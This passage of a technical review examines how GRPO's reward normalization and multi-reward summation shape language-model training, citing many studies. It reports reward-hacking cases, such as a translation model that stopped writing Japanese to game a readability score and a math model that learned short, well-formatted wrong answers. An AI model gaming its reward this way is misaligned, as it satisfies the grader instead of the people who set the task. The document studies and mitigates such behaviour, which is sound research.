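The same arithmetic applies to a response that exploits a flaw in the reward. If one response in eight gets a 1 this way and the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65. With graded rewards, its advantage is also 2.65 if it scores only 0.51 and the other seven score 0.50. Without division by the standard deviation, that advantage would be 0.00875.

An exploit should be more dangerous than a lucky guess, because a guess succeeds only sometimes, while a reliable exploit earns extra reward whenever the policy uses it, so the updates keep making it more likely. Once every response in a group uses the exploit, the rewards may become equal and the advantages zero, and nothing in that group then moves the policy away from it.

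This account of rare exploits is an inference from the formula. The direct evidence concerns differences present in most groups, not tricks that appeared once in a thousand responses. Wang and Yu showed that agents and models learned to exploit a small reward term when division amplified it, and that removing the division prevented the collapse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes a similar problem in image generation to tiny score differences between similar pictures, which division magnifies until the model overfits to the grader's quirks. None of these studies measured how fast a rare exploit spread with and without division.

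A rare exploit might not spread, for two reasons. If the policy uses it once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it. And if the other responses in the group differ widely in reward, an exploit that adds only 0.01 to the reward gets a small advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies such an exploit most when the model has little else to learn from, such as when every response fails.

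### What each remedy discards

The main remedies differ in how they treat the two groups from the start of this section. The table shows the advantage of the best response in each group, assuming for the batch-wide method that the batch contains only these two groups:

| Method | Rewards 0.501, 0.500, 0.500, 0.499 | Rewards 2, 1, 1, 0 | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 1.41 | How large the differences are in each group |
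| No division | 0.001 | 1 | None about differences within or between groups |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 0.002 | 2 | The overall scale of each batch |
| Constant of 0.1 in the denominator | 0.010 | 1.24 | Part of the size of large differences |
| Skip groups with a standard deviation below 0.01 | 0 | 1.41 | All differences in skipped groups, and their size in the rest |
| Round rewards to the nearest 0.1 | 0 | 1.41 | Most differences below 0.1, and the size of the rest |

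Leaving out the division preserves the most information and has the best experimental support. In Yu's single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics, accuracy fell to zero with division and ended at 67.5% without it. But without division, small differences stay small, so the policy learns slowly from them even when they are real and important. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that division adapts the step size to each prompt, but its proofs assume right-or-wrong rewards, so they don't show that division is better for groups with nearly equal rewards.

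Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation also avoids magnifying small reward differences within a group, provided that other groups in the batch have larger ones. When Wang used this method with the prediction bonus, the agent reached 48.4% without collapsing, compared with 55.2% for a matching run without the bonus. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap could be due to chance. The method would not prevent magnification in a batch where every response fails, because the standard deviation would then come entirely from the bonus.

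Increasing the constant added to the standard deviation is a compromise between dividing by it and not dividing at all. A constant of 0.1 reduces the advantages in the 0.501 group by more than 99%, but it reduces those in groups of eight with both right and wrong answers by only 17% to 23%. The constant has to suit the scale of the rewards, because if a trainer multiplies all rewards by 1,000, the same constant has almost no effect.

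Skipping groups requires the right test. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends removing prompts with low reward variance, but a length penalty can give a group of wrong answers enough variance to pass. Yu compared two filters in standard DAPO software. Accuracy ended at 16.0% when the filter checked the total reward and at 76.3% when it checked only whether the answers were correct. The second filter also removes any useful differences between wrong answers, such as partial credit for a nearly complete solution.

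Coarser rewards can remove noise before the division, but they create jumps at the boundaries. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns rewards of 0.551 and 0.549 into 0.6 and 0.5, and the division then gives this difference full weight. Li and colleagues used a coarse reward with a clearer meaning, giving a title 1 if anyone in the thread had suggested it and 0 otherwise. This discards the number of people who suggested each title, but in their main dataset 88% of titles had only one person suggesting them. With list lengths controlled, the coarse and fractional rewards gave almost the same results in that task.

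## Combining several rewards in one update

Designers often want several qualities in one response, such as a correct answer, a required format and a reasonable length. They usually write a reward for each quality and give GRPO the sum. A high reward for one quality can offset a low reward for another, so responses that differ in ways the designer cares about can get the same advantage. The reward that varies most within the group also has the most effect on the advantages, even if another matters more to the designer.

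### Ties in the total

Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0, 1, 1 and 0 for politeness. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The correct but rude response gets the same advantage as the two that are polite but wrong. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, so the three responses are still tied.

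The tie is harmless if the designer values a point of politeness exactly as much as a point of correctness. Otherwise, the simplest fix is to change the weights. Counting correctness twice gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO's advantages become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

### Why the largest spread dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward in a large group:

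$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,\hat A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group, and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For uncorrelated rewards, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on the update. Dr. GRPO gives the same correlations, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number does not change its correlation with each reward.

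Whether this is a fault depends on where the spread comes from. A learned reward model's scores have arbitrary units, so a designer who adds the scores of two such models may accidentally give one five times the weight of the other. But suppose both rewards are either 0 or 1, half the responses are correct, and 1% break a safety rule. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, also a ratio of five to one, but a point of safety still counts as much as a point of correctness. Safety has little influence on the update because there are few violations to correct.

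Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to standardize each reward separately within the group before adding them, which is known as *decoupled normalization*:

$$\hat A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_{i,j}-\bar R_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $j$ indexes the responses and $K$ is the number of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever its units.

Correlated rewards can still have unequal influence. If two of three rewards measure the same thing and the third is unrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, so the duplicated quality has twice the influence of the third. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, each reward's correlation with the advantage is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which approaches zero as the rewards come into direct conflict ($\rho \to -1$).

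An experiment by Ichihara and colleagues seems to show the effect of such a conflict. They trained models with a reward model that favours long responses and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. With decoupled normalization, Qwen2.5-3B's reward-model score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the reward-model score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. The researchers consider staying near the original model the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it also means that training with decoupled normalization achieved very little.

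### The translator that stopped writing Japanese

They also asked models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using two rewards: BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Under GRPO, the readability score varied more than the BLEURT score, and Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with decoupled normalization gave a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

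The English sentence has the higher total, 1.56 against 1.09, so GRPO was increasing the reward it was given. The flaw was in the readability score, which rated English text as very readable Japanese. Decoupled normalization helped by making that score count for less. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the resulting model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO and 42.6% for Dr. GRPO.

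The same thing happened when Llama translated into Chinese with a different readability score. The researchers then repaired the score by adding a large penalty for text in any other language:

| Share of output not in Chinese | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Decoupled normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readability score | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Score with the penalty | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

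Fixing the reward removed most of the difference between the methods. GRPO's win rate against the original model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that decoupled normalization reached with the same penalty.

Another test suggests that putting the rewards on a common scale mattered more than normalizing them within each group. The researchers normalized each reward using a mean and standard deviation that they estimated once, on older translation data, and kept fixed during training. Neither this method nor decoupled normalization led to reward hacking, and decoupled normalization did only slightly better. However, fixed scales can be wrong for new data, and Ichihara and colleagues report that this can make learning unstable.

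The third experiment has limited relevance to neglected goals because its three rewards were all based on the same underlying value of the chosen action. The policy chose among 50 actions. The rewards added noise to that value with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO learned slowly, and decoupled normalization found better actions faster.

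The large spread in this test came entirely from noise, and all three rewards had the same best action. While the policy still picks all actions about equally often, real differences between actions account for about 9% of the variance of the summed reward and about 84% of the variance of the decoupled advantage. Decoupling therefore helped by giving a noisy reward less weight. If the noise had been in the reward with the smallest spread, decoupling would have amplified it, much as GRPO's division amplifies noise in groups with nearly equal rewards.

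### How decoupling breaks a tie

Decoupled normalization does separate the four responses from the start of this section. The correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the politeness scores one of 0.5:

| Response | Correctness | Politeness | Decoupled advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rude | 1.73 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, polite | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
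| Wrong, polite | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, rude | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 | −1.73 |

The correct response scores higher only because correctness was rarer in this group, though nobody specified that the rarer quality should count for more. If one response had been polite and two had been correct, the polite response would have scored higher.

For two right-or-wrong rewards, the gap between a response that satisfies only the first and one that satisfies only the second is $1/\sigma_1-1/\sigma_2$. Its sign depends on which reward is more lopsided in the group. If the policy satisfies each criterion equally often, the sign depends on chance and can reverse from one group to the next. The gap averages to zero over many groups, so breaking these ties only adds noise.

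Some ties remain even after decoupling. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of decoupled normalization that also standardizes the final advantages across the batch. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are all 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. The paper states that its method gives nonzero advantages here, but its formula gives $0.71-0.71$, $0.71-0.71$ and $-1.41+1.41$, which are all exactly zero.

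The same cancellation happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same total for every response in the group. The second reward is then a constant minus the first, so their standard deviations are equal and their deviations from the mean are opposite. Decoupling can produce nonzero advantages in such a group only if there are at least three rewards. For example, if the first response satisfies only one criterion, the second only another, and the third and fourth only a third criterion, the totals are all 1, but the decoupled advantages are 0.15, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.15, which again favor the responses that satisfy rarer criteria.

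In groups of two or three responses, all mixed right-or-wrong rewards have the same standard deviation, so decoupling is equivalent to Dr. GRPO with a larger step. The two methods begin to differ with four responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with pairs, where GRPO assigns the same advantages whether one response leads by two criteria or by one. They acknowledge that leaving out the division by the standard deviation also fixes this.

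### Criteria that are almost always met

Decoupling gives more weight to any criterion that nearly all responses meet or nearly all fail. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and seven have the right format, and the badly formatted one is correct. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −0.77, the same as a wrong answer in the right format. Decoupled normalization gives it −1.65, the lowest advantage in the group, and gives the wrong answers −0.62.

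*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar reversal and proposes a correction. The correction multiplies each standardized reward by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ measures, from 0 to 1, how close the reward's batch average is to its maximum, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. If the batch averages match this group's and $\gamma=1$, correctness is multiplied by 0.5 and format by 0.125. The badly formatted correct answer then gets 0.17 and the wrong answers get −0.45, before the final standardization across the batch.

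On math benchmarks, this discount gave higher accuracy than plain decoupling in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. It would be a poor choice for some other goals, such as safety. If 99% of responses are safe, a designer probably still wants a heavy penalty for the unsafe 1%. Decoupled normalization provides that penalty, but the discount nearly removes it. The discount also treats a low average reward as room for improvement, even when grader errors prevent the average from rising.

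### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared decoupled normalization with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, models learned to call software tools in a required format, with four responses per question. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
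|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| No division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Decoupled normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Decoupled normalization | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% result is a reason to keep the division when rewards have different scales, even though omitting it was the best-supported remedy for groups with nearly equal rewards. The scales alone can't explain the result, because GRPO's division leaves the ratio between the two rewards unchanged within any one group, and training with GRPO still taught the format. The likelier explanation is how much influence each group has. When all the calls in a group score the same, only the format reward differs, and the total reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. When the call scores differ widely, the standard deviation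 can be around 3. GRPO gives both kinds of group similar influence, but without the division the second kind can have about six times as much, enough to outweigh what the first kind teaches about format. Putting both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 would test this explanation.

On math problems, models earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, decoupled normalization produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with decoupled normalization and 23.1% with GRPO. But all three models were more accurate on AIME before training, when the length of their responses was unrestricted.

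Decoupling's advantage on length is expected. Once only one response in 16 is too long, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for correctness in an evenly split group, so decoupling gives a point of length reward about twice the weight of a point of correctness reward. This doesn't explain why accuracy often improved as well. Liu and colleagues also found that, with the smallest model, GRPO's accuracy on the training problems declined after about 400 steps, while accuracy with decoupling kept rising.

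On programming tasks with two rewards, decoupled normalization raised the test pass rate by 1 to 3 percentage points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but fewer responses were too long and fewer programs crashed.

### Evidence from other researchers

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, found a much larger benefit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good language. They evaluated it on DCScore, which measures how correct and complete a description is. The model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with decoupled normalization and 38.0 after training on the summed rewards. The language reward dropped to zero when a description was much shorter or longer than the reference, so it may have had the largest spread and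 dominated the sum.

By contrast, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found almost no difference between GRPO and decoupled normalization at three of four model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with seven rewards and measured the average share of programs that passed every test on four benchmarks:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | GRPO | Decoupled normalization | CorrGRPO |
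|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

This task probably had few harmful ties to break. Four of the rewards form a chain in which a program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. The designers also gave the rewards unequal weights, with the largest for passing the tests.

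CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' own method, keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts, so GRPO divides by a smaller number when rewards conflict. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.22 at a correlation of −0.9, so a one-point lead counts 4.4 times as much in the second case. CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, which keeps this effect but removes the influence of the rewards' scales on the divisor. With a single reward, the sum is 1 and CorrGRPO becomes Dr. GRPO.

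CorrGRPO still divides the whole group by one number, so it cannot change how much one reward counts relative to another within the group, and it leaves all of GRPO's ties in place. But it scored higher than decoupled normalization at all four model sizes, so its gains must have come from changing the balance between groups.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, also compared the two older methods, GRPO and decoupling. On tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, decoupling raised the share of responses in the correct format from 64.4% to 93.8%, but accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.1%. On science questions, decoupling's combined score was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's for one model, 0.1 higher for another and 0.7 lower for a third. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods were nearly identical. Decoupling seems to help most when one reward would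 otherwise dominate another, and little when the rewards already have suitable weights.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the total reward was badly misleading. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

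A wrong answer that passes both the format and length checks earns 2 points, the same as a correct answer that fails one of them and more than a correct answer that fails both. As these wrong answers became common, fewer groups contained a correct response, so the policy had fewer chances to learn from correct answers.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Leaving out a small constant, reward $i$ gets a weight proportional to

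$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\cdot\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\cdot\ln\!\big(1+e^{-k_p\Delta_i}\big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the reward's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation across recent batches' responses, and $\Delta_i$ is its latest improvement. The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set how strongly each factor responds. The three factors are large for rewards that lag behind the others, vary a lot or have stopped improving.

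The shift can be drastic. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, 95% satisfy each of the other two criteria, and nothing is changing. With the default constants, accuracy gets about 96% of the total weight. These are the average results on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
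| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Decoupled normalization, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights, but fixed weights had the higher average across the three scores. That is unsurprising, because the fixed-weight objective also weighted the scores equally. AMRP is better when accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the result, if the other two scores split the rest equally. Most people who want a mathematics model would choose AMRP, which means that equal weights did not reflect their priorities.

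The trade-off was milder when Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations. AMRP improved both answer correctness, from 37.4 to 65.7, and citation quality, from 81.0 to 85.4. A weakness of the rule's formula is that it treats a low, erratic reward as a neglected goal, even if the reward is low because the task is impossible or erratic because the grader is noisy.

Decoupled normalization recovered 15 of the 23 points of accuracy without changing the stated weights. The mean of the three scores was almost the same as with GRPO, so decoupled normalization mainly changed the trade-off among them.

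### What a weight means

In a summed reward, the weights fix how much a point of one reward is worth relative to a point of another. If correctness has a weight of 3 and format a weight of 1, one point of correctness is worth three points of format in every group. After decoupling, a point of reward $i$ is worth $w_i/\sigma_i$, which changes with the prompt and with the policy's progress. The weights now set how much each reward influences the update. This suits learned scores with arbitrary units, but it's a disadvantage when the designer wants a specific trade-off between points of different rewards.

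Weights can also fail to have the intended effect when one goal is much easier than another. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the share of overlong responses barely changed under either method. The share clearly increased on AIME only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The length limit was so easy to satisfy that the policy did so even for a smaller reward. Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy half of the total weight, but fixed-weight training reached an accuracy of 45.9%, below the original model's.

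### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. This *conditioned reward* changes the order of the four possible responses:

| Response | Separate rewards | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

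Conditioning breaks the tie between a long correct answer and a short wrong one in the direction the designer chose. It also creates a new tie between short and long wrong answers, which is usually harmless and can be useful. When every answer in a group is wrong, none earns a reward for brevity, so the group cannot train the policy to give shorter wrong answers.

On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

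| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Decoupled normalization, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Decoupled normalization, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and with decoupling the trained model finally beat the original. Conditioning also led to a larger share of long responses, which the designer might accept on hard problems. The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses increased steadily.

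A condition on a reward can fail if the model has an easy way to satisfy it. Ye and colleagues counted the language reward only when a description's length fell within a set range relative to the reference length. With an upper limit of three times the reference length and no lower limit, descriptions shrank to an average length of 80 and DCScore was 39.4. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised the average length to 313 and DCScore to 54.0. But in head-to-head comparisons, these longer descriptions did worse than those from a run with an upper limit of twice the reference length.

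### Training a separate policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues avoid adding the rewards during training. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another that learns to produce responses that do badly on any of them. To write a response, it combines the policies' scores for each possible next token:

$$z=\sum_{k}\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-}$$

The scores $z_k^+$ come from the policy for reward $k$, and $z^-$ comes from the policy that learned the failures. The designer chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ and can change them after training. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy it acts as. Memory and computation still grow with the number of policies, but running them in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single model.

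In the earlier example, the policy for correctness learns from the correct but rude response, and the policy for politeness learns from the polite but wrong ones, so the two rewards don't cancel before training. But the designer still has to decide how to trade correctness against politeness. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the ideal combined policy multiplies a response's old probability by an exponential of the weighted sum of its rewards, with a penalty for failures. If two responses have equal weighted sums and equal penalties, their probabilities therefore change by the same factor, and the update favors neither. The separate policies keep the information needed to choose between them later, so a developer can serve users with different priorities from one training run.

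The rewards also still compete to some extent during training, because every policy except the one for failures updates the shared model. When all the rewards shared a single policy and failures kept a separate one, tool-calling accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 52.6%.

On tool calling, PRISM scored slightly higher than decoupled normalization on format (95.2% against 93.8%) and on accuracy in the benchmark's own test (53.5% against 52.1%). On science questions, it led the best alternative by 17.8 points with one model, mostly because far more of its responses had the right format, and by 0.6 points with another. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points with a third model, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't follow the formula used in the other rows. Applying the same formula throughout reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

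### Do more distinct advantages carry more information?

Liu and colleagues argue for decoupling partly by counting the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. This count rises much faster with decoupling as the group size or the number of rewards increases, and they describe the result as a more expressive training signal.

Extra distinctions between responses are easy to create, but they are useful only if they place responses in an order that the designer would endorse. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, all eight combinations of three yes-or-no rewards have different totals, but these weights impose a strict order of priority that the designer may not want. Adding a small random number to every reward would also separate all the responses, but the added differences would be noise.

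The experiments also give little evidence that the count explains the results. CorrGRPO keeps all of GRPO's ties and still did better than decoupling on code. Conditioning the length reward improved accuracy on AIME even though the number of different totals stayed at three. In translation, fixed scales prevented reward hacking about as well as decoupling did, which suggests that the benefit came from rebalancing the rewards. Decoupled normalization is a reasonable default when the scales are arbitrary and the goals are about equally important, but the designer still has to specify any preference among the goals.

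With only a few yes-or-no rewards, the designer can supply that preference directly by ranking the possible combinations before training. Two rewards have four combinations and three have eight, so the designer can find the ties in a few minutes and decide, for example, whether a short wrong answer should earn as much as a long correct one.

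## Rewards for variety within a group

When two answers to a prompt are equally good, an ordinary reward is the same whether the policy keeps producing both or only one, and chance differences between samples can push the policy towards one. To encourage variety, designers can add a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of their group. But subtracting the group mean cancels part of that bonus, and in groups of two it can cancel all of it.

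### Drift between equal answers

Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, solves it by geometry 40% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so the average reward depends only on how often the policy is right. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a policy that always uses algebra and one that uses both methods equally can both reach the maximum average reward.

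Say that in one group of eight, four responses use algebra, two use geometry and two are wrong. The group mean is 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.25. If each method has its own parameter, algebra's rises by $4\times0.25=1$ step and geometry's by only 0.5, purely because algebra came up more often. The next group may favour geometry. But once algebra is ahead, it also tends to come up more often. Lochab and colleagues give the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers as

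$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\Big]=\eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ is the group size and $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct response. The formula treats $A^+$ as fixed. In fact it shrinks as the policy makes fewer mistakes, and the drift stops when every response is correct.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find instead that GRPO's average update does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, and that only sampling noise does. They model training as a natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps for rare answers and so exactly offsets how seldom they are sampled. Ordinary gradients don't do this, so the first result is probably closer to how language models train. In both accounts, the policy still ends up losing answers.

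*Rate or Fate?* compares the noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival can take over a small population by luck.

Lochab and colleagues tested this on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, one came to dominate in each of the five runs. The first did so in three runs and the other two in one run each. When the starting odds were 4:2:1, the output that was initially most likely came to dominate every time. An answer that has become rare has difficulty recovering because it is seldom sampled. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only 8% of groups of eight.

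An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being unpredictable, even when that means spreading probability over wrong answers. In the same toy problem, stronger bonuses kept the correct answers balanced but made mistakes more common. A penalty for moving away from the initial model works better against pure drift. At the optimum, a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the initial odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards, so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged. But if one method is slightly more reliable, with $\Delta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, its odds grow 148-fold. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack A Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result and reports training runs with such penalties that still ended in a sudden loss of accuracy.

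Lochab and colleagues instead shift some of the advantage from common correct responses to rare ones. Across three models, this raised the average share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.0 points on one model and barely changed on the others. The method measures rarity by the probability of the exact text, so an unusual wording of a common solution also counts as rare.

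### Why subtracting the group mean is no longer harmless

A more direct approach is to reward variety itself. The trainer might give a response a bonus for each other response in the group that uses a different method, or multiply its quality score by its average distance from the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses multiplication in a method called DARLING.

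With these rewards, the group mean depends on the response being scored, even if the trainer leaves that response's own reward out of the mean, so subtracting it can change the average update. For example, a geometric solution in a group of algebraic ones raises the other responses' rewards, which raises the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the geometric solution's reward. This baseline is an action-dependent control variate, like those Tucker and colleagues examined, but it lacks the correction that keeps the average update right.

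Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived the average update for group-dependent rewards in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They define two quantities for a response $y$. Its own value, $\mathrm{own}(y)$, is its expected reward. Its externality, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$, is the expected total reward of the other $K-1$ responses when $y$ is in the group. For an ordinary reward, the externality is the same for every response and has no effect on the average update.

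RLOO's advantage is a response's reward minus the mean of the others' rewards, which on average is $\mathrm{own}(y)-\mathrm{ext}(y)/(K-1)$. If the goal is the average reward of the whole group, however, a response deserves credit for everything it adds, which is $\mathrm{own}(y)+\mathrm{ext}(y)$. Both are cases of one formula:

$$g_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

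The true gradient has $\alpha=1$. A baseline from outside the group gives $\alpha=0$, which leaves out a response's effect on the other responses' rewards. RLOO and GRPO have $\alpha=-1/(K-1)$, which gives that effect the wrong sign. The formula is exact for any reward that treats the other responses symmetrically. The only version of GRPO it covers is Dr. GRPO, which Gao and colleagues call "GRPO".

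When $\alpha$ is negative, lowering the mean reward of the other responses by one point benefits a response as much as raising its own reward by one point. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, where only relative results count.

A designer who wants each response to earn only its own reward, rather than to raise the group's total, needs $\alpha=0$, which the group mean doesn't produce either. Gao and colleagues also note that the published methods they study mostly judge success by a property of the whole set, such as the number of different answers, which requires $\alpha=1$.

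### Groups of two

The effect is most extreme when $K=2$. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two responses' ordinary rewards, and let both receive a bonus $\lambda d$ that depends on how different they are. The mean contains the same bonus, so it cancels:

$$A_1=f_1+\lambda d-\Big(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}+\lambda d\Big)=\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation can't bring the bonus back, because it leaves only the sign of $f_1-f_2$.

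Take a policy that always solves the problem, by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, with a bonus of 1 when the two responses use different methods. An algebraic solution earns the bonus 20% of the time and a geometric one 80% of the time. The other response earns it equally often, so the externality has the same values. With the log-odds of algebra as the only parameter, the gradients of the bonus are:

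| Credit for the effect on the other response | Algebra | Geometry | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ($\alpha=1$, the true gradient) | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.192 |
| None ($\alpha=0$) | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.096 |
| Negative ($\alpha=-1$, RLOO and Dr. GRPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true gradient moves the policy back towards an even mix, while RLOO and Dr. GRPO leave it where it is.

In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. A pairwise bonus has a weight of 2 in the true gradient, one for each response in the pair, and a weight of $1-1/(K-1)$ under RLOO and Dr. GRPO. The surviving fraction is therefore

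$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

which is 0 for groups of two, $1/3$ for groups of four and $3/7$ for groups of eight. It never reaches one half, because a very large group only brings $\alpha$ up to zero.

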